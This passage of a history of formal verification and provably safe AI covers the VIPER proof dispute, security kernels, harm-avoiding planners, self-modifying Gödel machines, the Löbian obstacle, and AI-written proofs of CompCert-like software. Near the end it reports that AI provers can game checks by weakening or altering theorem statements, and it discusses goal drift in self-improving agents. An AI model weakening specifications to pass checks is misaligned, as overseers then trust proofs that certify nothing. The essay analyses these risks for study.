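McCarthy therefore held that the safety of the landings was a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes. He thought that justifying the theory raised the same problems, "real or fake", as in any other branch of applied mathematics. This is a good reply to Fetzer because it separates the claims a proof supports from those that need other evidence, such as a record of how often sensors fail or pilots mishear. It also partly answers De Millo and colleagues, because pilots and air-traffic controllers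 could read four lines like those in the table and object to them, even though nobody will read 20,000 lines of proof.

Engineers already had models and measurements for physical parts such as radar, but McCarthy didn't say how to build a theory of pilots. Assuming that pilots always obey would make the theory simple but false. A realistic theory would have to allow for their mistakes and could at best show that collisions are rare.

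### Programs that keep their promises

McCarthy used the same ideas in a proposed programming language, Elephant 2000, named for the sayings that an elephant is faithful and never forgets. *Elephant 2000* (McCarthy, 1990), an incomplete draft from April of that year, describes programs whose inputs and outputs are questions, answers, offers, requests and promises. Some of the conditions for a program to be correct follow from what these mean: "Answers should be truthful, and promises should be kept." McCarthy called such conditions "intrinsic" because the text of the program determines them. A computer could generate them as sentences of logic, so nobody would have to remember to write them.

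McCarthy's example was airline reservations. An ordinary program keeps a table of bookings and has to update it correctly, but an Elephant program can refer directly to the past, so a passenger has a reservation if he "has made one and hasn't cancelled it". In an earlier draft (McCarthy, 1989), he treated a reservation as a promise that the passenger can have a certain seat on a certain flight.

Suppose Ann reserves seat 12A on Monday and cancels on Tuesday. Bob reserves it on Wednesday, and then both ask whether they have a reservation. The intrinsic conditions require the program to answer "no" to Ann and "yes" to Bob. If it later assigns 12A to someone else while Bob's reservation still stands, it has broken a promise and is therefore incorrect. A later abstract adds that answers should be responsive as well as truthful, so the program shouldn't merely tell Bob that he either has a reservation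 or doesn't.

McCarthy did not attribute morals to such programs. He wrote that there is no need to call them honest or faithful, and that a program can make a promise without believing that keeping it will help anyone. For many purposes it is enough to ask whether the program does what it promised.

The advantage for safety is that some requirements come from the meaning of what the program communicates, so they are harder to overlook, but they cover only part of the problem. If a clerk cancels the wrong booking, the program's answer will agree with its records and still mislead Bob. Whether Bob gets to sit in 12A depends on the airline and the weather, so it belongs to the perlocutionary specification. A program can also keep a promise it should never have made. Elephant 2000 was only a proposal, and according to the April draft, not all of its features had been worked out.

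In the same draft McCarthy gave his two kinds of specification the plainer names "input-output" and "accomplishment". He rarely came closer to describing safety as something one might prove than when he wrote that the ultimate goal for an air-traffic program was to verify that it prevents collisions.

### VIPER, the chip with a proof

While McCarthy was writing these drafts, a dispute began in Britain over VIPER, a microprocessor that the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) had designed for uses where a failure could kill people, such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. Its designers kept it simple, made it stop whenever it detected an error, and intended from the start that it be verified. A marketing leaflet described it as the first commercially available microprocessor with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms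 to it".

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had done the formal proofs, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* what she had and hadn't proved. RSRE described VIPER at several levels of detail. The top level specifies how each instruction changes the memory and registers. The "major-state" level breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. The "block" level describes units such as the one that does arithmetic, and the gate level gives the circuit itself.

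| Link between descriptions | What supported it |
|---|---|
| Top level and major-state level | Cohn completed a formal proof. |
| Top level and block level | Cohn worked out how the block model carries out each instruction, but did not finish comparing the results with the top level. |
| Block level and gate level | RSRE checked the design by an elaborate simulation, without a formal proof. |
| Gate level and physical chip | Manufacturing and testing. No proof is possible. |

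Both descriptions in the completed proof use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof does not establish that VIPER adds correctly. The top-level specification also leaves out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time. A proof that VIPER met this specification would therefore not have covered some of the features its designers had added for safety.

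Cohn found minor errors in the top-level and major-state models, but none of them showed up in the chips. Although this was reassuring about the chips, it raised a worry about the proof, because it suggested that the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Her own formal description of the block level at first had two signal names swapped. She deduced plausible results from it and discovered the mistake only later, by chance inspection. A machine had checked millions of small inferences without exposing the mistake, because it was in the premises.

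Cohn concluded that one can only relate a description of a chip to a description of what was intended, not verify the chip or the intention itself. Either description may be wrong. She offered what she called a non-expert guess that this kind of correctness still contributed little to the reliability of whole systems. She considered one published claim about the gate-level design arguably false, and warned that such claims could have catastrophic results if people took them as assurances that the design could not fail.

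NASA commissioned a review from an American company, Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) agreed that there was not enough evidence to claim that the gate-level design had been proved correct. They also found that the specification does not define what its addition operation means for positive and negative whole numbers, or when a result is too large to represent. A programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds two such numbers.

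In a foreword to their report, John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded that the proof was incomplete and, citing Fetzer, that one cannot strictly claim a proof of any physical device. He was still confident in the chip because of informal argument, simulation and testing. His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into making the design correct, and it was paying for a second, independent gate-level design in case of faults in the design software or in manufacturing. These precautions were a better reason to trust VIPER than the leaflet's claim of a proof.

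By then the dispute had reached customers and politicians. A defence minister had told Parliament in April 1988 that he expected critical defence equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates. Teknis, an Australian company that was using VIPER in a control system for railway signals and crossings, threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a news report reposted in Randell (1990), *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip*. Charter Technologies, which sold software for the chip, sued the ministry in 1991, and the ministry denied its allegations. In May of that year, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for deaths caused by errors in VIPER's design (Hansard, 1991). Charter went out of business before any court could rule on what "proof" meant.

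### Who wanted proofs, and what they accepted

The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this dispute and the wider history of machine-checked proof. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the dispute a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, distinguished the logicians' conception of proof, a formal deduction in which every step follows a rule, from the mathematicians', a rigorous argument that convinces experts. Cohn used the first standard. Somebody might have defended RSRE's mixture of proof, simulation and informal reasoning on the second, but a customer who read the leaflet could not tell which standard applied.

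MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) examines how people come to trust computers on which lives and secrets depend. Hamilton's notes on its first chapter, in *Shelves of Technical Books* (2002), report MacKenzie's view that everyone in the field would accept two limits on proof. The specification may not capture what safety requires, and the physical machine may not behave like its mathematical model. The open questions were therefore who wanted proofs despite these limits, and how much proof they would settle for.

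In the United States, the most important customers were the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which mainly wanted to protect secrets. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace this demand to the 1960s, when many people began to share one computer at once. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that such a system must treat its users' programs as hostile. Teams that the military hired to break into existing systems always succeeded, even after expensive repairs. In 1972 a panel working for the Air Force recommended putting all security functions into a small "kernel", and suggested program proofs as one way to ensure that it worked. A proof is more attractive for such systems than for ordinary software because an enemy will search for the one case that the testers missed.

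The proofs needed a definition of security. The standard one, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, had two main rules. A program may not read files classified above its own clearance, and a program that reads secret files may not write to less secret ones. But a computer can obey both rules and still leak secrets. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared program both have access to an unclassified file, and the computer blocks writing to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone. The uncleared program receives each bit by trying to write to the file and checking whether the computer blocks it. In McCarthy's terms, a proof that the rules hold is illocutionary, but keeping the secret is a perlocutionary goal.

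In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by reducing every file and user to the lowest security level. McLean claimed that one could prove Bell and LaPadula's main theorem for this system, although it protects nothing. Whether this refutes their model is still disputed, but it illustrates how much a proof of security depends on the definition of security.

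The agencies also had to decide whether a proof should cover a system's code or only its specification. The Department of Defense published the final version of its criteria, which became known as the Orange Book, in 1985, and a centre within the NSA evaluated products against them. Even the highest rating, A1, required only a "design proof", which shows that a system's specification agrees with the security model. It did not require a "code proof" that the program meets the specification. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could write the code while an unrelated team proved things about a specification. Neumann, who had worked on such proofs at SRI, defended the policy. He argued that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole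 system, its makers would have changed it. He wanted to use proofs mainly to find flaws.

Both were right about different things. A design proof can expose a bad design early and cheaply, but the buyer learns little from it about the program he will run. VIPER's customers had encountered the same difference between a verified description and a product.

The decision was also practical. In one early project, highly trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code a day, and probably fewer than 200 people had that training. SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines. At that rate, a code proof would have taken one specialist about 7 to 20 years.

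Even systems with design proofs were hard to sell. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of the original SCOMP. DEC spent most of the 1980s on a secure kernel for its VAX computers, then cancelled it for lack of a market. Evaluation took years, export controls kept out foreign buyers, and government departments that had asked for strong security often settled for cheaper and newer products. MacKenzie and Pottinger thought in 1997 that safety was replacing security as the leading use of formal verification, and that Europe mattered far more in safety work than it had in security work. Britain's Ministry of Defence had issued an interim standard in 1991 that required proofs for the most safety-critical systems, according to a timeline in *Shelves of Technical Books*.

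## 1994 to 2015: the first proposals for provably safe agents

The customers for VIPER and SCOMP wanted proofs about machines whose behaviour the designers had already fixed. It is harder to prove things about a program that makes its own plans, because nobody knows in advance what it will do. In the 1990s a few researchers began to ask for guarantees about such programs, and later about programs that rewrite themselves.

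### Plans that do no damage

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined a program that is told to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The Advice Taker's rule for action also allowed a program to reach its goal by harmful means.

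They gave the planner two kinds of constraint. If C is a statement about some object, dont-disturb(C) forbids the planner to make C false at any step, for any object of which it was true at the start. The weaker restore(C) requires only that C be true again when the plan ends. A user who wants to protect files that have no backup can write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

This means that every file now on the disk must stay there unless a copy is on tape. Suppose the planner has to free some space and considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a research paper that nobody has backed up. It compares the effect of the command with the constraint and finds that they conflict unless paper.tex is on tape. It then has four options:

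- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage. Here the file exists, so this doesn't apply.
- **Confront.** If the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false. Deletion has no such condition.
- **Evade.** The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

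On a computer with a tape drive, the planner can repair the plan by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it. Without a tape drive, it has to reject the deletion. If there is no other way to free the space, it disobeys the order, because dont-disturb takes priority over what the user asks for.

If the user wants to print a compressed file and has specified restore(compressed(f)), the planner first finds the plan "uncompress, print" and then adds "compress" to clean up. But orders take priority over restore, so if the user orders the file to be left uncompressed, the planner doesn't recompress it. The method can miss a plan whose side effects are reversible, because the planner doesn't go back and choose another way to reach the goal when it finds that it can't undo the effects of the first.

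Weld and Etzioni had considered making the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless. They called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. With a numerical score for every state of the world, the agent could have to compare all possible plans. They therefore limited what a user could say about harm so that the planner could check each new action quickly.

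An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so the constraints never contradict each other, but they also leave out the part of Asimov's law about inaction. Weld and Etzioni expected people to find a machine that tried to stop them from harming themselves "extremely annoying", and feared that it might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about the initial state, nothing else may change the world, and each action must have exactly the effects in its description. If somebody erases the tape after the agent has made the copy, the approved plan destroys the paper. Weld and Etzioni said that weakening these assumptions was the most important problem they had left open.

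Their paper doesn't cite McCarthy, but it has indirect links to his work. They based their descriptions of actions on a language by Edwin Pednault, who had presented it as a middle ground between McCarthy's situation calculus and STRIPS, an early planner from SRI. They also cited Shoham's work on time and thanked Steve Hanks, who had helped to discover the Yale shooting problem.

### McCarthy's robots that observe themselves

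By then McCarthy was working on what a robot needs to know about its own mind. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) treated consciousness of self as having certain facts about one's own mental processes. He described the mechanism in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, who thought computers could not have awareness or understanding. McCarthy set aside part of the robot's memory as its "consciousness". A sentence has to enter this part before the robot can reason with it. The robot's conclusions also go into this part, and older sentences move out to the main memory.

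Such a robot could observe its goals, its intentions and how it had arrived at its beliefs. McCarthy thought the last of these was necessary because most of its important beliefs would come from non-monotonic reasoning and might be wrong. In a later draft, McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives this formula for a machine's knowledge of its own battery:

Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

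In situation s, the machine knows that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of this. A machine with a broken sensor should instead know that it may not be aware of a low battery. This matters for safety because a robot that knew its gauge was unreliable could look for other evidence before opening a valve. But it would first have to find out that the gauge was faulty, and the formula doesn't include a way to do that.

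A robot may also need to know what it doesn't know. If it can deduce a telephone number from its memory, it can easily conclude that it knows the number. To conclude that it doesn't, it has to show that no number follows from its memory. A contradictory memory implies every sentence, so showing that even one sentence doesn't follow amounts to showing that the memory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. McCarthy proposed that the robot instead prove a weaker conclusion, that no number follows if its memory is consistent. It would then know to look in the phone book. In an abstract he revised until 2002, McCarthy (1995) noted that no programs yet did much introspection of this kind.

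McCarthy did not want robots to copy everything in the human mind. Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that a sufficiently intelligent robot would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours. McCarthy thought that robots would have such emotions only if someone made a special effort to provide them, and that nobody should. A blog post, *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011), reproduces the section of the 1995 paper that gives his reasons.

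McCarthy's main argument against giving robots human-like emotions follows from non-monotonic reasoning, in which considering more facts can lead a robot to withdraw a conclusion. He believed that emotions bring whole classes of ideas into consciousness. Anger, for example, brings up ideas about the target and ways to attack it. A designer could imitate panic with a variable for the level of fear that controls which sentences the robot considers, but the robot might then act on a conclusion that other facts would have led it to withdraw. McCarthy also warned against subgoals that persist after their original purpose is gone, as when people learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents and keep them for their own sake. Finally, he worried that people would treat a visibly sad or angry robot as a person, and thought that human society was "complicated enough already".

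The first two reasons are in substance about safety, since they concern keeping a machine's behaviour under the control of its goals. McCarthy presented them as design advice and didn't mention accidents or proofs. He did not rule out robots acting against people, but if a robot was supposed to react against people considered harmful, he wanted it to weigh that reaction against its other goals instead of panicking. His worry about robots that seem like persons is mostly social.

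McCarthy's (2004) short story *The Robot and the Baby* describes a household robot whose designers have forbidden it to imitate a person. A neglectful mother tells the robot to love her dying baby. The robot calculates that pretending to love the baby is worth 0.002 more than obeying the rule, so it puts on a doll's face and a woman's voice. Engineers read its diary, written as logical sentences, and find no malfunction. They also find that raising one coefficient by 0.05 would prevent the robot from doing this again. The story suggests that McCarthy expected readable reasoning to let people discover exactly why a machine acted, even when none of them had predicted the action. The head of the robot company also follows a rule that would limit a machine's power over decisions, "Never ask an AI system what to do," and asks only for the consequences of his options.

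### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 1958 McCarthy had wanted even the mechanism that improved the Advice Taker to be open to improvement. He didn't say how the program would know that a change was good. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, proposed that it should have to prove it. His design, in *Gödel Machines*, works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever is known about its environment. They also define a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it is.
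2. A part of the program called the proof searcher generates possible changes to the software, together with possible proofs about them.
3. When it finds a proof that making a certain change now is worth more than leaving the software alone and searching further, the machine makes the change. The change may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that each such change is "globally optimal". Suppose the machine finds a way to run 10% faster. Before adopting it, the machine must prove that doing so has a higher expected value than waiting for a better change. Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007), adds that users can choose any utility function. The changes are therefore optimal only relative to that function and to the axioms. A machine with a harmful goal would rewrite itself to pursue that goal more effectively.

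The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a provable improvement. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber wrote that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. That is true if people also need a proof, but programmers often improve software by trial and error. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code this way, testing each change on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof. McCarthy had wanted proofs to replace this kind of testing.

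Schmidhuber was mainly interested in efficiency, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for proofs on safety grounds. An AI that improves itself might do so many times in a row, and each change could accidentally alter its goals. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes, and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving ten million. Testing can hardly establish that the risk per change is much lower than one in a million. Yudkowsky pointed out that chip designers face a similar problem with millions of transistors, and use machine-checked proofs for part of the work.

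The calculation is a good reason to want something stronger than tests, but it assumes that the risks are independent. A mistake in the axioms or the original goal will carry over into every proof, however many changes the machine makes. Proving that a change preserves the goal also doesn't show that the goal was good. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, included both requirements when they called for systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". They cited Weld and Etzioni as well as Yudkowsky, but not McCarthy.

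Schmidhuber named Gödel's self-referential formulas as his inspiration. His machine only resembles the Advice Taker, as Yudkowsky's argument only resembles McCarthy's case against debugging.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" that a program which requires proof may be unable to approve even a copy of itself. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors like itself.

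Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. Program A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is good, meaning that it serves A's goal. One possible action is to hand over control to program B, which is faster but uses the same theory and rule. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

1. To hand over, A needs a proof in T that whatever B does will be good.
2. A can read B's code and prove that B takes an action b only if □(b is good).
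3. To get from "T proves that b is good" to "b is good", A needs the principle □φ → φ, with "b is good" for φ. In other words, A has to prove in T that this theorem of T would be true.
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ itself.
5. A can therefore use the principle only for actions that T already proves to be good. It would have to examine B's future actions one by one, and there would be little point in building B.

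Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add the assumption "not φ" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

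People who trust T can read B's code, see that it acts only on proofs in T, and approve it because they believe T's theorems are true. A can't approve B on that basis because its rule forbids it to act on any belief it hasn't proved in T. In McCarthy's terms, A can establish the illocutionary claim that B will follow the rule, but not the perlocutionary claim that B's actions will achieve the goal.

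One remedy is to give A a stronger theory, T plus the principle □φ → φ for every φ. A can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only programs that use a theory weaker than T, so the reasoning gets weaker with each generation. If A starts with ten such layers above T, its successors reach T after ten generations. Herreshoff and Benja Fallenstein, also of MIRI, found infinite sequences of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next, so the succession need not end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded these methods as technical workarounds that did not fully explain how a rational agent should trust itself.

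Simply letting an agent trust its successors leads to another problem, which Fallenstein and Nate Soares described in 2014. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. It reasons that its next version will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so it can safely leave the job to that version. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

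Others have replaced certainty with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches some first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

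A simpler solution for safety is to let the program rewrite everything except a small proof checker, which must approve every action that affects the outside world. This combines the trusted kernel of LCF with McCarthy and Hayes's "Missouri program", which checked a proof before it acted. A no longer has to certify B, because the people who installed the checker have already decided to trust T. The drawbacks are that the machine can never improve its basic logic and can't act without a proof. Whether these are acceptable depends on how much one wants the machine to change without human approval. The obstacle is serious if a machine must certify its own successors indefinitely, but much less so if people are willing to keep certifying them.

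Work on tiling goes back to Gödel and Löb. In 1995, McCarthy had met the limit set by Gödel's theorem in his telephone number example, and had also settled for a conclusion that assumed consistency. The two responses are similar, but this isn't evidence that one led to the other.

### Robots that must prove an action permissible

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello had proposed a more direct use of proof in 2005, in which a robot would act only if it could prove that the action was permissible under an ethical code that people had chosen. They wrote the code in deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation to ordinary logic. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds and permissible when it doesn't. They used the philosopher John Horty's version, in which what an agent ought to do depends on which of its choices lead to better outcomes,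 given what other agents may do. They implemented this logic in Athena, a proof system that Arkoudas had designed.

Their example is a hospital with two robots. One could end a patient's life support so that the organs can go to five other people. The other could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. A harsh code that counts only the total benefit may permit both actions, while a code that forbids harming a patient in one's care permits neither. The people in charge can use the proof system to work out what each code implies before they install it.

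People still have to choose the ethical code, and a false premise can still lead the proof to a false conclusion. If a loose wire makes a living patient appear dead, for example, the robot may prove that it is allowed to switch off the life support. A rule that blocks every unproved action can also do harm, because a patient in intensive care can die if the robot does nothing.

Later work from Bringsjord's laboratory comes closer to McCarthy's interest in introspection. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues argue that moral competence seems to require self-consciousness, because a moral agent must know what it itself ought to do. A mouse, for example, can't tell itself that it ought to share its cheese even if its brother refuses. They report that their robot Cogito could provably pass the mirror test, which requires an animal or machine to recognise itself. McCarthy wanted robots to observe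 themselves so that they could carry out their tasks, whereas Bringsjord's group wanted this for ethics. The group called its method "logicist", which places it in the tradition McCarthy founded. But a shared label is weaker evidence of influence than a citation of a particular idea, so the connection to his work on robots is best treated as a resemblance.

### Verification in the 2015 research priorities

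In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI. With it came a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, divides the technical work into four parts:

| Area | Question |
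|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorized access? |
| Control | If I built the system wrong, can I fix it? |

Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects. McCarthy had drawn much the same distinction between validity and verification when he listed a wrong specification among the ways a verified program can fail. However, the documented link is to Weld and Etzioni, whom the survey quotes as warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is "some credible means of making them safe".

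The survey suggests building AI systems on verified software and dividing them into components, such as one that predicts and one that chooses actions. If researchers could prove something about each component, they might combine the results into a guarantee about the whole. According to the survey, the main difference from ordinary verification is that a robot's designer has only partial knowledge of the robot's surroundings. The survey therefore suggests that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real environment. This makes the proof easier by making the claim weaker, since a robot that floods a basement because of a faulty gauge could still pass such a test.

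Learning adds another difficulty because it changes the program after people have verified it. Learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error will be at most ε". But most of these guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases, or that a single agent can observe everything relevant. Even when those assumptions hold, according to the survey, a useful guarantee can require impractically many examples. One can also prove that a program correctly implements a learning method, but this doesn't establish what the program will learn.

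The list of priorities also mentions the Löbian obstacle as a difficulty in verifying systems that modify themselves many times, and leaves open whether it can be overcome. So by 2015 formal verification was one part of a widely supported programme for AI safety. According to the survey, the best way to gain confidence in large AI systems may be better engineering methods and standards.

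## 2006 to 2026: proofs of real software, by people and then by AI

When the 2015 survey suggested building AI systems on verified software, little such software existed. The best-known examples were CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, and seL4, the kernel of an operating system. Each had taken specialists years. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing proofs about comparable programs in weeks.

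### A compiler and a kernel

Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute Inria, published the first proofs about CompCert in 2006. The theorem resembles McCarthy and Painter's, but it covers most of C instead of sums. If CompCert successfully compiles a program, the resulting assembly code can visibly do only what the C program could have done. Once the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the theorem no longer restricts the assembly code.

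CompCert translates a program in a series of passes. Each pass has its own proof, and together these proofs imply the theorem about the whole compiler. For the pass that decides which variables the processor should keep in its registers, Leroy proved the correctness of a small program that checks each result, rather than of the method that produces it.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work over five years. The theorem doesn't cover the code that reads the C source text, or the assembler and linker that turn CompCert's output into an executable program. The German engine maker MTU has used CompCert to compile software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

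In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research laboratory, completed the main proof about seL4, a kernel, which controls a computer's memory and decides which program runs when. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and that the proof shows the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, with each person verifying about two lines of C per working day. Specialists in the 1970s and 1980s had verified two to six lines a day, though usually for weaker properties.

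Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof began, and the work on the proof exposed another 144. The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some assembly code were correct. By 2013 the team no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct, because it had proved that the machine code matched the C code. It had also proved that seL4 keeps programs from reading each other's data without permission. This last proof does not cover timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

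### What attackers and testers found

DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. At the start, hired attackers easily took over a small quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software, and later that of an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird, using seL4 and other components with proofs of particular properties. The attackers had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with control of its camera software, but they couldn't reach the flight controls.

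Little Bird went six weeks without a break-in, whereas the attackers whom the military had hired in the 1960s and 1970s always got in. This does not prove that the helicopter was secure, and nobody had proved that it would fly safely. The camera software had no proof either, but seL4 kept it apart from the flight controls, so the designers could stop this kind of attack while leaving most of the helicopter's code unproved.

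The best evidence about CompCert came from "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah. Their program Csmith generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

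CompCert had bugs too. The first ones that led to wrong results were in the unproved front end, which prepared the program for the proved passes. Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. In one case CompCert produced an instruction that subtracted 44,432 from an address, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The description had left out this limit, so the faulty instruction was consistent with the proof, but the assembler rejected it. After the repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no case in which CompCert silently produced wrong code.

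In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington published "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems". They spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers keep consistent copies of the same data, and found 16 bugs. One could make Verdi lose data if the computer crashed while saving a snapshot. Another allowed IronFleet's build tool to report a program as verified when it wasn't.

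| Where the bug lay | CompCert, 2011 | Three distributed systems, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a proof | No wrong-code bugs | No bugs in the protocols |
| Unproved code around it | Several wrong-code bugs in the front end | 11 |
| Description of the machine | 2 | – |
| Specification | – | 3 |
| Verification tools | – | 2 |

Both studies support McCarthy's reply to Fetzer and to De Millo and colleagues. People looked hard for errors in the proved code, and the errors they found were in the premises. However, most of the bugs in the 2017 study are of a kind missing from McCarthy's list of what can still go wrong. He assumed that people would verify the whole program, but in practice they verified the most difficult part and left the code connecting it to the network and the disk without a proof.

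### The model proposes, the checker rejects

Two lines of code a day is too slow for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this, and argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for them. They work with a proof checker as follows:

1. Somebody states the theorem, for example that the larger-of-two program meets its specification.
2. The language model writes a proof.
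3. The checker goes through the proof. If a step does not follow, it rejects the proof and reports what remains to be shown.
4. The model uses this report to try again.

If the model handles only the case a < b, the checker reports that the other case is still open. If the model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the checker rejects it. In Kleppmann's words, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a bad guess wastes only computing time. Nobody has to trust the model, just as with the search programs outside an LCF-style kernel.

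The argument applies only to the proof, not to the theorem. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that a successful check in Lean doesn't show that the AI kept the statement it was supposed to prove, or that it submitted the file that people later reviewed. FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, a system for checking the work of AI provers, has rules to deal with this.

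Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example of a formal statement that fails to match the intended claim. Researchers gave a translation model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's Lean version made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. In another test, an AI's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

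A simple safeguard for well-known theorems is to compare the statement with one that other people wrote. When a team of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in just under two weeks, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. With this proof, a computer could verify McCarthy's program from 1970, which adds four integers correctly unless Fermat's last theorem is false. But most software has no standard statement of what it should do, so somebody has to write one and others have to read it.

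### A kernel in 102 days

Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, somewhat fewer than seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that the proof took 102 days, including the time to build the framework for it. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of xv6.

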